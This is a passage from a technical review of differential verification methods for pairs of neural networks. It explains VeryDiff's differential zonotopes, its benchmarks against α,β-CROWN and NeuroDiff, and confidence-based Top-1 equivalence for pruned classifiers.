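The largest gains came with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that polynomials approximate much more accurately. For a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, Kern and colleagues proved an error of at most 0.0003 with GELU and 2.93 with ReLU. Both bounds hold over the whole input space, whereas the earlier experiments covered only small boxes around single images. Training with a penalty on large weights helped achieve these bounds. The proofs leave out the random noise that encryption adds, which Kern and colleagues measured separately and found to be small.

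Convolutional networks for colour photographs (CIFAR-10) were harder. With polynomials of degree 247, the proven error bound was 0.93 for the smaller GELU network but 18.64 for the larger one, about half the range of its scores. The larger network's accuracy on test images fell only from 77.28% to 75.13%, so its actual errors are probably much smaller than the bound.

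## VeryDiff: tracking the difference with zonotopes (2024 to 2025)

The single-network verifiers that Paulsen and colleagues ran on merged networks in 2020 did badly, but such verifiers later improved a great deal. In 2024, Habeeb and Prabhakar verified merged networks with α,β-CROWN in *Approximate Conformance Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. If this works well enough, special rules for pairs of neurons are unnecessary. Teuber and colleagues took the paper as a challenge to differential verification. They replied with a new differential tool, VeryDiff, and compared it with α,β-CROWN. Their reply covers only networks with similar weights. They posted it in October 2024, and it appeared in the 2025 proceedings of TACAS, a conference on verification tools.

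VeryDiff pairs neurons and carries their differences from layer to layer, as NeuroDiff does. It uses zonotopes where NeuroDiff uses symbolic intervals.

### Zonotopes

An affine form is an expression c + g1e1 + g2e2 + ..., where c and the g's are fixed numbers and each symbol e can take any value between -1 and 1. For example, an input that ranges over [4, 6] is 5 + e1. A zonotope is a list of affine forms, one for each neuron in a layer, that share the same symbols. The c's make up its centre, and the coefficients of each symbol make up a generator. A box of inputs needs one symbol per input.

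A verifier needs three operations on zonotopes:

- **Weights.** If a layer's values are c + Ge, where the columns of G are the generators, the next layer's weighted sums are (Wc + b) + (WG)e. This step is exact and takes only matrix multiplications.
- **Bounds.** A symbol can move a value by at most the size of its coefficient. An affine form therefore lies between c - S and c + S, where S is the sum of the absolute coefficients.
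- **ReLU.** A neuron that is always on keeps its form, and one that is always off becomes 0. An unstable neuron needs an approximation.

For an unstable neuron whose input y ranges from l to u, let λ = u/(u - l). The output lies between the two parallel lines λy and λ(y - l), which are -λl apart. The zonotope takes the line halfway between them and adds a new symbol s for the position inside the band:

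a = λy - λl/2 - (λl/2)s.

The printed version of this rule omits the λ in front of the centre of y. This makes no difference if the centre is 0. But for an input between -1 and 3, the printed version puts the output between 0.25 and 1 at y = 0, where the ReLU gives 0, so a tool that implements the rule as printed is unsound.

A zonotope has a single expression, so its upper and lower bounds are always parallel, whereas the two expressions of a symbolic interval can have different slopes. In exchange, the zonotope assigns a symbol to the slack of every unstable neuron, and later layers can carry that symbol forward and partly cancel it. NeuroDiff also adds symbols, but only for the unstable pairs that its heuristic selects.

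### A third zonotope for the difference

Teuber and colleagues propagate three zonotopes through the layers: one for f, one for f' and a differential zonotope for f' - f. They use f - f', so the signs here are the reverse of theirs.

Both networks receive the same x, so the forms for f and f' use the same input symbols. Their unstable neurons add separate slack symbols, s for f and t for f'. The differential zonotope can contain the input symbols, s and t, and also has its own slack symbols, r. Its coefficients all start at zero because the two inputs are equal.

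At each set of weights, VeryDiff applies the formula

d = Wz + (W' - W)a' + (b' - b).

This is ReluDiff's formula with the roles of the two networks swapped. In the zonotope, W multiplies every coefficient of z, and the weight change multiplies the coefficients of a'. The slack built up in f' therefore enters the difference scaled down by the weight change, and the slack in f does not enter at this step. The formula is linear, so the step adds no new slack.

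At a ReLU layer, VeryDiff computes the output forms a and a' for the two networks, then uses the states of the two neurons to pick a rule for the difference. In the table, the paired neurons have inputs n in [L, U] and n' in [L', U'], and d lies in [P, Q].

| Neuron in f | Neuron in f' | Affine form for z |
|---|---|---|
| always off | always off | 0 |
| always off | always on | n' |
| always on | always off | -n |
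| always on | always on | d |
| unstable | always off | -a |
| always off | unstable | a' |
| unstable | always on | d + λn - μ + μr, with λ = -L/(U - L) and μ = λU/2 |
| always on | unstable | d - λ'n' + μ' + μ'r, with λ' = -L'/(U' - L') and μ' = λ'U'/2 |
| unstable | unstable, P < 0 < Q | κ(d - Q) + M/2 + (M/2)r, with κ = -P/(Q - P) and M = max(-P, Q) |

The rules down to and including the two that use -a and a' only reuse forms that VeryDiff already has, so they add no further slack.

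The rules for a pair with one always-on and one unstable neuron come from the identity ReLU(n) = n + max(0, -n). If the neuron in f is the unstable one, then

z = n' - ReLU(n) = d - max(0, -n).

The last term is a ReLU with input -n, so the usual band applies. If n is never more than slightly negative, this band is narrow and z is almost exactly d.

If both neurons are unstable, z lies between 0 and d, so a band must cover both. In the table's rule, the lower line is NeuroDiff's lower plane, and the upper line runs parallel to it, M above. When d never changes sign, VeryDiff uses a different slope, placing z between 0 and Q if d is never negative, and between d and d - P if d is never positive.

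VeryDiff's band is M wide for every d. The gap between NeuroDiff's two planes changes linearly from -P at the lowest d to Q at the highest. If d ranges from -1 to 3, NeuroDiff's gap grows from 1 to 3, while VeryDiff's is always 3. No pair of parallel lines in d alone can bound z more tightly, because the true z can be anything from 0 to Q at d = Q, and anything from P to 0 at d = P.

For two identical networks, P and Q are both 0, so the printed formula for the slope gives 0/0. Any slope between 0 and 1 then gives the right answer, but an implementation has to choose one.

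By the soundness theorem, for every input x in the region, a single assignment of values to the symbols makes the forms of the three zonotopes equal f(x), f'(x) and f'(x) - f(x). The proof goes layer by layer. The weight step preserves these equalities. At an unstable neuron, the true output lies inside the band, so some value of the new symbol gives that output.

### A two-neuron example

The first layer of the network from the NeuroDiff section has two neurons, which compute 1.9x1 - 1.9x2 and 1.1x1 + x2, with both inputs in [-2, 2]. Let the output be 2.1a1 - a2. Rounding the weights gives f', which computes 2x1 - 2x2 and x1 + x2 and outputs 2a1' - a2'.

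With x1 = 2e1 and x2 = 2e2, the neurons' inputs are

- 3.8e1 - 3.8e2 and 2.2e1 + 2e2 in f;
- 4e1 - 4e2 and 2e1 + 2e2 in f'.

All four are unstable, and their ranges are symmetric around 0, so λ is 1/2 everywhere. The outputs become

- a1 = 1.9e1 - 1.9e2 + 1.9 + 1.9s1 and a2 = 1.1e1 + e2 + 1.05 + 1.05s2;
- a1' = 2e1 - 2e2 + 2 + 2t1 and a2' = e1 + e2 + 1 + t2.

The simplest way to bound the difference is to subtract these forms. The result is

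0.11e1 - 0.01e2 + 0.06 + 4t1 - t2 - 3.99s1 + 1.05s2.

The input terms nearly cancel, but the slack terms do not, because 4t1 and 3.99s1 use different symbols and the zonotopes do not encode that t1 and s1 take similar values for the same x. The slack terms account for nearly all of the resulting interval, [-10.10, 10.22].

The differential zonotope starts from the differences that enter the ReLUs, which are d1 = 0.2e1 - 0.2e2 and d2 = -0.2e1. The rule for two unstable neurons gives

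z1 = 0.1e1 - 0.1e2 + 0.2r1 and z2 = -0.1e1 + 0.1r2.

The only weight that changes in the output is the one on the first neuron, from 2.1 to 2. The formula for the weights therefore gives 2.1z1 - z2 - 0.1a1', which is

0.11e1 - 0.01e2 - 0.2 + 0.42r1 - 0.1r2 - 0.2t1.

The input terms are the same as in the direct subtraction, but the slack coefficients now add up to 0.72 instead of 10.04. The slack of a1' has the coefficient 0.2 instead of 4.

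| Method | Bound on f' - f | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the two zonotopes | [-10.10, 10.22] | 20.32 |
| Differential zonotope | [-1.04, 0.64] | 1.68 |
| True range | [-0.18, 0.24] | 0.42 |

Shared symbols also help when two paths meet. The second layer of the full network has another neuron, which computes 0.9a1 + 1.1a2 in f, and its difference contains 0.18r1. If the output subtracts this neuron from the previous one, the r1 terms combine to 0.42r1 - 0.18r1 = 0.24r1. With separate numerical bounds, the slack would add up to 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.6.

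The full network applies another ReLU to each of these neurons before the subtraction. All four neurons of the second layer are unstable, and VeryDiff's published rules give [-1.95, 1.75] for the output difference. NeuroDiff's bound on the same network is [-1.65, 1.18], and the planes alone give [-1.97, 1.42]. VeryDiff's single-pass bound is a little looser on this network because each pair in the second layer has to fit into a band of constant width, whereas NeuroDiff's sloped planes let almost everything through unchanged.

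Athavale and colleagues compare the two zonotope methods on a small network and an exact copy of it. Their differential zonotope gives the bound [0, 0] on the difference, while propagating the two networks' zonotopes separately accumulates error.

### Checking and splitting

To check epsilon-equivalence, VeryDiff bounds every output of the differential zonotope. If all the bounds lie between −ε and ε, it has proved equivalence on that input box. In the example, one pass proves equivalence for any ε above 1.04.

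Otherwise VeryDiff looks for a counterexample. It runs both networks on the centre of the box and on the inputs where the zonotope indicates the largest violation. For the upper end in the example, that input is x1 = 2 and x2 = -2 (e1 = 1 and e2 = -1). The actual difference there is 0.24, the true maximum, so this input would be a counterexample for ε = 0.2.

If neither step settles the box, VeryDiff halves it along one input, which it chooses by a different rule from ReluDiff's. An input influences an output directly, by the size of its coefficient, and indirectly, through the slack symbols. A slack symbol's coefficient measures how much the symbol widens the bound, but not which inputs made its neuron unstable. VeryDiff therefore stores, for each slack symbol, how strongly every input affected that neuron, including effects through earlier slack symbols. It adds up each input's direct and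 indirect influences on all outputs of both networks, multiplies the sum by the width of the input's range, and splits the box along the input with the largest result.

In the example, s1 comes from a neuron with coefficients 3.8 and -3.8, so x1 and x2 each have an influence of 3.8 on it. The totals over f and f' are about 41.4 for x1 and 45.3 for x2, so VeryDiff would cut x2.

Paulsen and colleagues had rejected rules based on the separate outputs, but VeryDiff's rule mostly counts slack, which a cut can remove. Teuber and colleagues report that the rule beat simpler ones in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures and leave a closer study for later.

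VeryDiff saves time by dropping the symbol of any input that has a fixed value, so a digit image with 15 free pixels needs 15 input symbols instead of 784. Each pair of unstable neurons slows it down by adding up to three slack symbols. On an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons, the coefficient tables can gain as many as 900 columns on top of the five for the inputs.

VeryDiff only splits input ranges and never individual neurons. Teuber and colleagues do not claim that it is complete.

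### The benchmarks

Earlier evaluations of ReluDiff and NeuroDiff used networks with weights truncated to 16 bits. Teuber and colleagues instead used pruned networks, most of them from VeriPrune, a 2024 tool by Wang and colleagues for networks with deleted neurons. Deleting a neuron is a larger change than truncating its weights, because the neuron is then always off in f'. This makes z equal to -a, so the neuron's entire activation becomes part of the difference.

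The epsilon-equivalence experiments use three families:

- **ACAS Xu.** The modified versions of the 45 networks lack between 5% and 30% of their neurons, chosen by the size of their weights. The regions are the usual safety-property regions and ε is 0.05.
- **Digits with deleted neurons.** The modified classifiers lack 5% of their neurons, and ε is 1. The regions come from NeuroDiff's experiments. In some of them every pixel varies by 3 to 6 grey levels, and in others 15 to 24 pixels are free.
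- **Retrained digit classifiers.** Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights themselves and trained the networks further to recover their accuracy. They included this family to check that difference tracking still helps after gradient descent has moved the remaining weights.

Teuber and colleagues left out every problem in the first two families in which the centre of the box already violates the property. Their main table covers these two families and compares VeryDiff with five tools. Two of these, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, are general verifiers, which they ran on merged networks. Marabou was the fastest tool in the 2024 competition that needed no graphics processor. MILPEquiv encodes both networks as a mixed-integer program, and NNEquiv enumerates the regions on which the networks are linear. Both were built for equivalence but ignore weight differences, and they come from earlier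 work by members of the same group. The fifth tool is NeuroDiff.

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with NeuroDiff separately because NeuroDiff's program checks a different property. It tests whether one chosen output, usually the score of the predicted class, changes by less than ε, whereas the standard definition covers all outputs. The program also chooses its splits based on that single output, and they saw no clear way to adapt it, so they ran VeryDiff on NeuroDiff's version of the property.

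Every tool had two minutes per problem and one thread on a desktop computer with a four-core 3.2 GHz processor. The last column gives VeryDiff's median speedup on the problems that both tools solved.

| Problems | Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | VeryDiff's median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, all outputs (306) | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15.4 |
| | Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141.3 |
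| | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37.3 |
| | MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7,224.8 |
| Digits, all outputs (701) | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 516.9 |
| | Marabou | 10 | 24 | 183.9 |
| | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 | 12.6 |
| ACAS Xu, one output (338) | VeryDiff | 169 | 161 | |
| | NeuroDiff | 121 | 79 | 43.1 |
| Digits, one output (1,089) | VeryDiff | 457 | 242 | |
| | NeuroDiff | 410 | 48 | 4.5 |

VeryDiff left only three of the 306 ACAS Xu problems unsolved. The digit problems were much harder, and it left 287 of 701 unsolved, compared with 416 for α,β-CROWN. All 701 use the smallest classifier, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The digit rows omit MILPEquiv because it timed out so often, finding 7 proofs and 28 counterexamples on the first 400 problems.

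VeryDiff is weaker at finding counterexamples. On the digit problems, α,β-CROWN found nearly twice as many, and even NNEquiv, which proved nothing there, found more than VeryDiff. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN leads because of its adversarial attacks, which search directly for counterexamples. They have not yet added such a search to VeryDiff.

### The speedup claims

VeryDiff's median speedup is above 10 in eight of the nine epsilon-equivalence comparisons, the exception being 4.5 against NeuroDiff on the digit problems. Teuber and colleagues warn that the median of 516.9 against α,β-CROWN may be exaggerated, because that tool's settings for digit networks devote 80% of its time to tightening the bounds of individual neurons. The median of 12.6 against NNEquiv on the digit problems is also less informative, because NNEquiv found no proofs there and the comparison is based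 entirely on counterexamples.

The speedups also cover only problems that both tools finished within two minutes, so they leave out problems that only one of them solved. The largest speedup in the experiments is a factor of 36,297, over MILPEquiv on ACAS Xu. Since MILPEquiv took at most 120 seconds, VeryDiff must have finished that problem in about 3 milliseconds or less, roughly the time for very few passes through a small network.

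The median speedup of 324.5 on the CERN particle-jet networks, given in the abstract as more than 300, is for proving a form of class agreement that applies only where the original network is confident. It is based on at most 18 problems, because α,β-CROWN solved no more than that. Teuber and colleagues report no epsilon-equivalence results for these networks.

VeryDiff proved 40% more problems than NeuroDiff, the most similar tool, on ACAS Xu and 11% more on the digits. The experiments do not show which part of VeryDiff is responsible. The looser bound on the toy network suggests that less computation per pass, a better splitting rule or the removal of fixed inputs matters at least as much as the zonotopes.

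### Is the merged network good enough?

Teuber and colleagues conclude that tailored tools still outperform the best general verifiers when the two networks have similar weights. The totals support this, but a second experiment in the preprint's appendix helps more in explaining why. They switched off VeryDiff's differential zonotope and kept everything else the same, so that VeryDiff subtracted the two networks' zonotopes as in the two-neuron example. This is in effect a merged-network analysis with VeryDiff's own splitting rule.

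| Problems | Proved with the differential zonotope | Proved without it | Median speedup from using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 150 | 149 | 0.8 |
| Digits, 5% of neurons deleted | 352 | 23 | 0.9 |
| Digits, pruned and retrained | 484 | 106 | 5.1 |

On ACAS Xu, the differential zonotope lets VeryDiff prove only one more problem, and the time spent computing it makes the typical problem slower. VeryDiff without it still proves 28 more problems than α,β-CROWN, so its lead over α,β-CROWN here is not evidence that tracking differences is necessary. These networks have only five inputs, so a tool with fast passes can split the input box until the separate zonotopes are tight enough for a proof.

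The digit networks have 784 inputs, too many for splitting to make up for a loose bound. VeryDiff proved 352 problems with the differential zonotope and 23 without it, while α,β-CROWN proved 175. Without the differential zonotope, the analysis fails completely on the larger input regions. The comparison between the two VeryDiff runs is the strongest evidence in the dispute, since only one component changed. The median speedup for this family is only 0.9, despite the fifteenfold gain in proofs, because it covers only the problems that both versions solved, which are the easy ones.

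The appendix table also contains an error. It lists 1,761 and 1,720 counterexamples for the digit family with deleted neurons, which has only 701 problems. The main table lists 62 for VeryDiff. Both tables list 352 proofs, so the mistake is probably confined to the counterexample column.

α,β-CROWN is built for graphics processors, but Teuber and colleagues adapted its recommended settings to a single processor thread so that all tools had the same hardware. They did not run Habeeb and Prabhakar's own program, reasoning that its method relies on merged networks and α,β-CROWN, which they had already included. Their results show that VeryDiff proves more problems on the same modest computer with a two-minute limit, but not how many more α,β-CROWN would prove on a graphics processor with a longer limit.

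### Problems in the older tools

Teuber and colleagues chose not to reuse the 16-bit networks from the ReluDiff and NeuroDiff papers because, they write, no available equivalence tool comes with a principled argument that its answers hold under floating-point arithmetic. They consider ReluDiff's outward rounding insufficient because it ignores rounding when the networks themselves run. This matters most for truncated weights, where the difference to be bounded is tiny. VeryDiff's soundness theorem also assumes exact real numbers. Because the 16-bit networks were left out, the experiments don't show how VeryDiff compares with NeuroDiff on the benchmark for which NeuroDiff was built.

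Marabou returned spurious counterexamples on 13 problems where all the other tools proved equivalence. Teuber and colleagues reported these cases to Marabou's developers as a possible bug. They also left VeriPrune out of the comparison because its publicly available implementation was bit-for-bit identical to ReluDiff, which NeuroDiff had already outperformed.

The original proof that finding a violation of epsilon-equivalence is in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) also had a gap, because it used the violating input itself as the solution to check. An earlier proof for single networks had the same flaw. Guessing which ReLUs are on and which are off fixes the proof. Both networks are then linear, so a linear program can efficiently find a violating input or show that none exists for that pattern. The problem's complexity class stays the same.

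### Later versions

The 2025 version of the paper has the same main results as the preprint and adds a description of the counterexample search. In 2026, Kern and colleagues used the method for networks that run on encrypted data, and Athavale and colleagues extended differential zonotopes to the robustness of a single network. Each paper shares an author with the VeryDiff paper, so neither is an independent replication.

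## Agreement on the predicted class (2025)

A classifier gives every class a score, and most programs that use it act only on the highest-scoring class. A bound on how far the scores move doesn't always show whether that class stays the same. Suppose a digit classifier scores an image 5.00 for "4" and 4.99 for "9", and its pruned version scores it 4.99 for "4" and 5.00 for "9". No score moved by more than 0.01, but the predicted class changed. Conversely, doubling every weight and bias in the output layer doubles all the scores, so two networks' scores can differ by a large amount even though the networks choose the same class for every input.

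Two networks f and f' are Top-1 equivalent on an input region if, for every input in the region, any class with the highest score in f also has the highest score in f'. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff did not check this property, but VeryDiff does. Teuber and colleagues tested pruned digit classifiers for both Top-1 and epsilon-equivalence and got different results for the two properties on some problems. Deciding Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, like deciding epsilon-equivalence, so it is easy to check that the networks disagree on a given input but hard to prove that no such input exists.

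### Comparing scores with linear programs

The predicted class depends on the order of the scores, which VeryDiff cannot read off its bounds on f' - f. It takes each pair of classes k and j in turn and looks for the largest value that f'_j - f'_k can reach where f predicts k. The search runs over the symbols of the three zonotopes under two kinds of constraint:

- class k has the highest score in f;
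- the scores of f' equal the scores of f plus the difference.

All of this is linear, so a linear-programming solver finds the maximum. If the maximum is zero or less for every pair of classes (a digit classifier has 90), f' never ranks another class above the one f chose, which proves Top-1 equivalence on that box. If some maximum is positive, VeryDiff runs both networks on the suspected counterexample and splits the box if they predict the same class.

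When checking agreement on the predicted class, VeryDiff uses the differential zonotope only in the constraint that links the two networks' scores. Teuber and colleagues turned off the differential zonotope and left the rest of VeryDiff unchanged, as they had done for epsilon-equivalence, but this time the simpler version did better.

| Problems | Proved with the differential zonotope | Proved without it | Counterexamples with it | Counterexamples without it |
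|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5% of neurons deleted (1,199) | 885 | 895 | 53 | 74 |
| Digits, pruned and retrained (2,400) | 1,401 | 1,433 | 131 | 152 |

The differential zonotope also slowed down the typical problem in both families, with a median speedup of 0.8. It had greatly increased the number of epsilon-equivalence proofs on digit classifiers, but for agreement on the predicted class it adds computing time without helping the proof. Without it, VeryDiff can split the region into smaller boxes within the two-minute limit.

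### Why a tighter difference bound does not help

Suppose f assigns an input to class k, and let m = f_k - f_j be the margin of k over class j. Let m' be the same margin in f'. Then m' = m + e, where e is the change in the margin from f to f'.

Top-1 equivalence requires m' ≥ 0, but the only assumption about f is that m ≥ 0. If the difference bound shows that e is at least -0.5, then m' is at least -0.5, which doesn't prove equivalence. A bound 500 times tighter gives m' ≥ -0.001, which is still not enough. The proof works only if the bound on e excludes negative values, and Teuber and colleagues expect that it usually won't. They conclude that this limit applies to differential verification in general, whether a tool stores its bounds as intervals, sloped expressions or zonotopes.

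The near-tie between "4" and "9" supports them. In a region that contains such inputs, the proof fails because a tiny real difference does change the class, rather than because the bounds are loose. If the border between two of f's classes runs through the region, Top-1 equivalence requires f' to have exactly the same border there, and pruning almost always shifts a border at least slightly. So in practice, Top-1 equivalence can hold only where f predicts one class k throughout. There it means that f and f' both always predict k, which a verifier can prove separately for each network. The digit problems use boxes around individual images, and many of these boxes probably lie well inside one class. This would explain how VeryDiff proved three quarters of the 1,199 problems without tracking differences.

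The argument has exceptions. An exact copy of f has e = 0, so m' = m and the proof succeeds even if the region crosses a border. A difference bound can also transfer a result from one network to the other. If a verifier has shown that f's margin is at least 3 throughout the region, and e is at least -0.5, then the margin of f' is at least 2.5. This saves little work when both networks are about equally hard to analyse, because the tool could probably have proved a positive margin for f' directly. It is more useful when one network is much easier to check. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses a difference bound to transfer a result from the pruned network to the original. If no score differs by more than τ between the two networks, and the pruned network's margin is above 2τ throughout the region, then the original classifies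 the whole region correctly. The factor of 2 is needed because the top score could fall by τ while a rival rises by τ.

### Agreement where the original is confident

A difference bound becomes useful once m starts above zero. Teuber and colleagues ensure this by requiring agreement only on inputs that the original network classifies with enough confidence. They took the idea from *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024), which deals with the robustness of single networks.

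Confidence here means the output of the softmax function, which turns scores z_1, ..., z_n into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax_i(z) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + ... + e^(z_n)).

For a threshold 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, the modified network f' is δ-Top-1 equivalent to f on a region if both networks predict the same class for every input in the region where f gives some class a confidence of at least δ. The VeryDiff paper's formula for confidence omits the exponentials from the softmax denominator, which is a misprint.

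For δ = 0.9, if one class has a confidence of at least 0.9, every other class has at most 0.1, so the ratio of the top confidence to any other is at least 9. The ratio of two softmax values is e raised to the difference of their scores, so the top score exceeds every other by at least ln 9, or about 2.20. If every score changes by less than 1.09, the gap shrinks by less than 2.18, so the predicted class cannot change.

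In general the margin is ln(δ/(1 - δ)), and each score may move by just under half of that.

| Confidence of f, at least | Margin over every other class | Safe change in each score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.09 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.29 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.45 |
| 0.9999999 | 16.12 | 8.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the property gives a two-class network no margin at all and becomes ordinary Top-1 equivalence.

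By the same arithmetic, a proof of epsilon-equivalence can also guarantee that two networks predict the same class. With ε = 1, the gap between two scores shrinks by less than 2, so the networks agree wherever f has a confidence of at least 0.881. VeryDiff's 352 proofs for the digit classifiers with deleted neurons covered all outputs at ε = 1, so they also guarantee agreement on every input above that confidence.

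A direct proof that two networks predict the same class can succeed even when the ε-bound on their output difference is too large to guarantee it. For example, if all ten scores are 3 higher in the second network, the margins between them don't change. VeryDiff's linear programs account for this because the expressions for the ten score differences share symbols, which cancel when one score is subtracted from another.

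### Softmax as linear constraints

A linear-programming solver cannot handle exponentials, but it can handle margins between scores. VeryDiff therefore reuses its linear programs for Top-1 equivalence with one constraint changed. The original network's top score must now exceed every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 - δ)), instead of only being at least as high.

Every input with a confidence of at least δ satisfies this constraint, so the method is sound. With two classes, the constraint and the confidence threshold describe exactly the same inputs. With more classes, some less confident inputs get through as well, because the constraint compares the top class with one rival at a time, while softmax adds all the rivals together. In a five-class network, each of the other four classes can be exactly 2.20 below the top. The top class then has a confidence of 9/13, or about 0.69. With ten classes,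 the figure is 0.5. In general, the lowest confidence that gets through is

δ / (δ(2 - n) + n - 1)

for n classes. A proof for δ = 0.9 thus covers somewhat more inputs than the property requires. The drawback is that VeryDiff may find a disagreement at an input where f has a confidence of only 0.7, which doesn't violate the property.

Athavale and colleagues had rewritten softmax in terms of the sigmoid function and approximated the sigmoid with straight pieces, 35 of them according to Teuber and colleagues. The error bound for this approximation is the same for every threshold, and the method lowers the threshold by that amount to stay sound. For five classes the amount is at least 1/3, so a threshold of 0.9 drops to 0.57 or less, compared with 0.69 for the margin constraint. At a threshold of 0.99, the margin constraint admits no confidence below 0.96, while the older method admits confidences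 down to about 0.66. Teuber and colleagues prove that the largest error of their constraint over all thresholds equals the smallest error the older method can have.

Deciding the new property is coNP-hard, so it is at least as hard as deciding Top-1 equivalence. The argument that Top-1 equivalence is in coNP relies on linear programs, which cannot represent softmax exactly, so it does not apply to the new property.

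### Particle jets and rice grains

Teuber and colleagues tested the property on two sets of small networks. The networks in one set have 40 to 160 hidden neurons and sort particle jets from the Large Hadron Collider into five classes, based on 16 measurements. They deleted 10% to 50% of the neurons in four of these networks and trained them for a further 0.1 or 1 epoch (a pass through the training data), which gave 40 modified networks. The input boxes extend up to three standard deviations in every measurement, so they cover a large part of the input space rather than the neighbourhood of one example. Combining the 40 networks with five box sizes and eight thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9999999 gives 1,600 problems, each with a ten-minute limit.

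Of these problems, 1,427 have a counterexample, partly because many of the modified networks no longer work well. The originals classify about 75% of jets correctly, but 17 of the 40 modified networks fall below 60%, some to about 35%. VeryDiff proved 77 of the remaining 173 problems and α,β-CROWN proved 18. The claim that VeryDiff certifies 327% more queries, or 4.3 times as many, comes from this comparison.

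The 77 proofs are not all independent, because agreement at a threshold of 0.9 implies agreement at each of the six higher thresholds. One network on one box can therefore contribute seven proofs. α,β-CROWN doesn't directly support the linear output constraints that the property needs, so Teuber and colleagues expressed them by adding a layer with 25 outputs to the merged network, an encoding that doesn't suit the tool. They also reused the settings they had adapted for ACAS Xu.

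Guarantees are most useful at low thresholds. α,β-CROWN proved a guarantee for only 10 of the 40 modified networks, and VeryDiff reached an equal or lower threshold for every one of them. The tools tied on three networks, but only at a threshold of 0.9999999, which requires the original network's top score to be at least 16 points ahead of the others.

Running VeryDiff without the differential zonotope shows how much of this lead comes from tracking differences. The second set of networks distinguishes two varieties of rice from seven measurements. Softmax needs no approximation for these networks because they have only two classes.

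| Networks | Problems | Proved with the differential zonotope | Proved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jets, pruned and retrained | 1,600 | 77 | 73 |
| Rice, pruned only | 640 | 236 | 200 |
| Rice, pruned and retrained | 1,152 | 347 | 339 |

On the jet networks, VeryDiff proves 73 problems without the differential zonotope, about four times as many as α,β-CROWN. With it, VeryDiff proves four more. Most of the 327% gain therefore comes from the rest of the tool, and perhaps from α,β-CROWN's disadvantages in this setting.

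The kind of proofs the differential zonotope adds matters more than the number. VeryDiff needed it to prove seven jet problems, all with thresholds between 0.9 and 0.9999. VeryDiff proved three others only without it, all at a threshold of 0.9999999. For one network with 10% of its neurons deleted, VeryDiff proved agreement at a threshold of 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without the differential zonotope, it made four times as many cuts in ten minutes and settled only 19% of the input box. At a threshold of 0.99, the differential zonotope made one proof 677 times faster.

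The advantage shrinks as the threshold approaches 1, because so few inputs remain that separate bounds are enough. It should also disappear near 0.5, where the property becomes Top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues conjecture that the gain peaks between 0.5 and 0.9, but they tested no thresholds strictly between those values.

### Inputs outside the guarantee

A proof at δ = 0.9 allows f' to predict any class on inputs where f's confidence is below 0.9. For the jet networks, this is a sizeable group. If a network's confidence matches its accuracy, its average confidence is about 0.75. Confidence in a five-class network can't be below 0.2, so at least a fifth of the inputs must have confidence below 0.9 to produce that average, and probably many more do. Pruning is also most likely to change the predicted class on these inputs. The property doesn't restrict the confidence of f' either,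 so f' may assign high confidence to a class to which f gave a low probability, as long as f's confidence in its own prediction was below 0.9.

The usefulness of the guarantee also depends on calibration. A network is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. An underconfident network may never reach the threshold in the region, and the property then holds without constraining f'. With an overconfident network, the guarantee covers many inputs that f gets wrong, and f' has to repeat those mistakes. Teuber and colleagues point to methods for training calibrated networks, but for equivalence they trust the original network, including its confidence. That is reasonable if someone has already validated f, but checking accuracy alone does not test calibration. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten raises its confidence without changing any predicted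 class.

The guarantee depends on the confidence of f, but usually only the smaller network f' runs on the device, so its user can't tell whether the current input is covered. A bound on the difference in scores solves this because it can be used with the confidence of either network. If every score differs by less than 1.09 and f' has a confidence of at least 0.9, then f would have chosen the same class.

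*SimCert* instead keeps the numerical bound on the outputs but requires it to hold only for a stated share of the input region, such as 99% of its volume. The exceptions can be anywhere in the region, including at inputs that f classifies with high confidence.

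## One network, two inputs (2024 to 2026)

The layer formula d = W'z + (W' - W)a also describes one network that runs on two inputs, x and x'. Here a and a' are the activations of the same neuron in the two runs, and z = a' - a. Because both runs use the same weights, the second term vanishes and d = Wz. The difference now enters at the input, where z is x' - x instead of zero. If no input value differs by more than ρ, the error recurrence keeps only its first term:

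δ_k ≤ ‖W_k‖ δ_{k-1}, with δ_0 = ρ.

With four matrices of norm 2 and ρ = 0.01, the outputs can differ by at most 0.16. As before, the tools get tighter bounds by treating each pair of neurons individually.

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) does this with a difference variable for every hidden neuron. It bounds the difference after a ReLU with the same two sloped lines as NeuroDiff, although it cites neither NeuroDiff nor ReluDiff. In its example, a network computes ReLU(ReLU(x1 + 0.5x2) - ReLU(-0.5x1 + x2)) for inputs in [-1, 1]. If each input may move by 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2. A linear program over two copies of the network bounds the change to [-2.85, 1.5] without difference variables and to [-0.275, 0.275] with them. Exact solvers failed to finish within a day on a network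 with 64 hidden neurons, while this method handled one with 5,824 in three and a half hours. Its bounds on the larger network were up to three times the largest change that an attack could find. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (2022) describes a method that propagates linear bounds on the same difference variables and adds branch and bound.

### Properties of several runs

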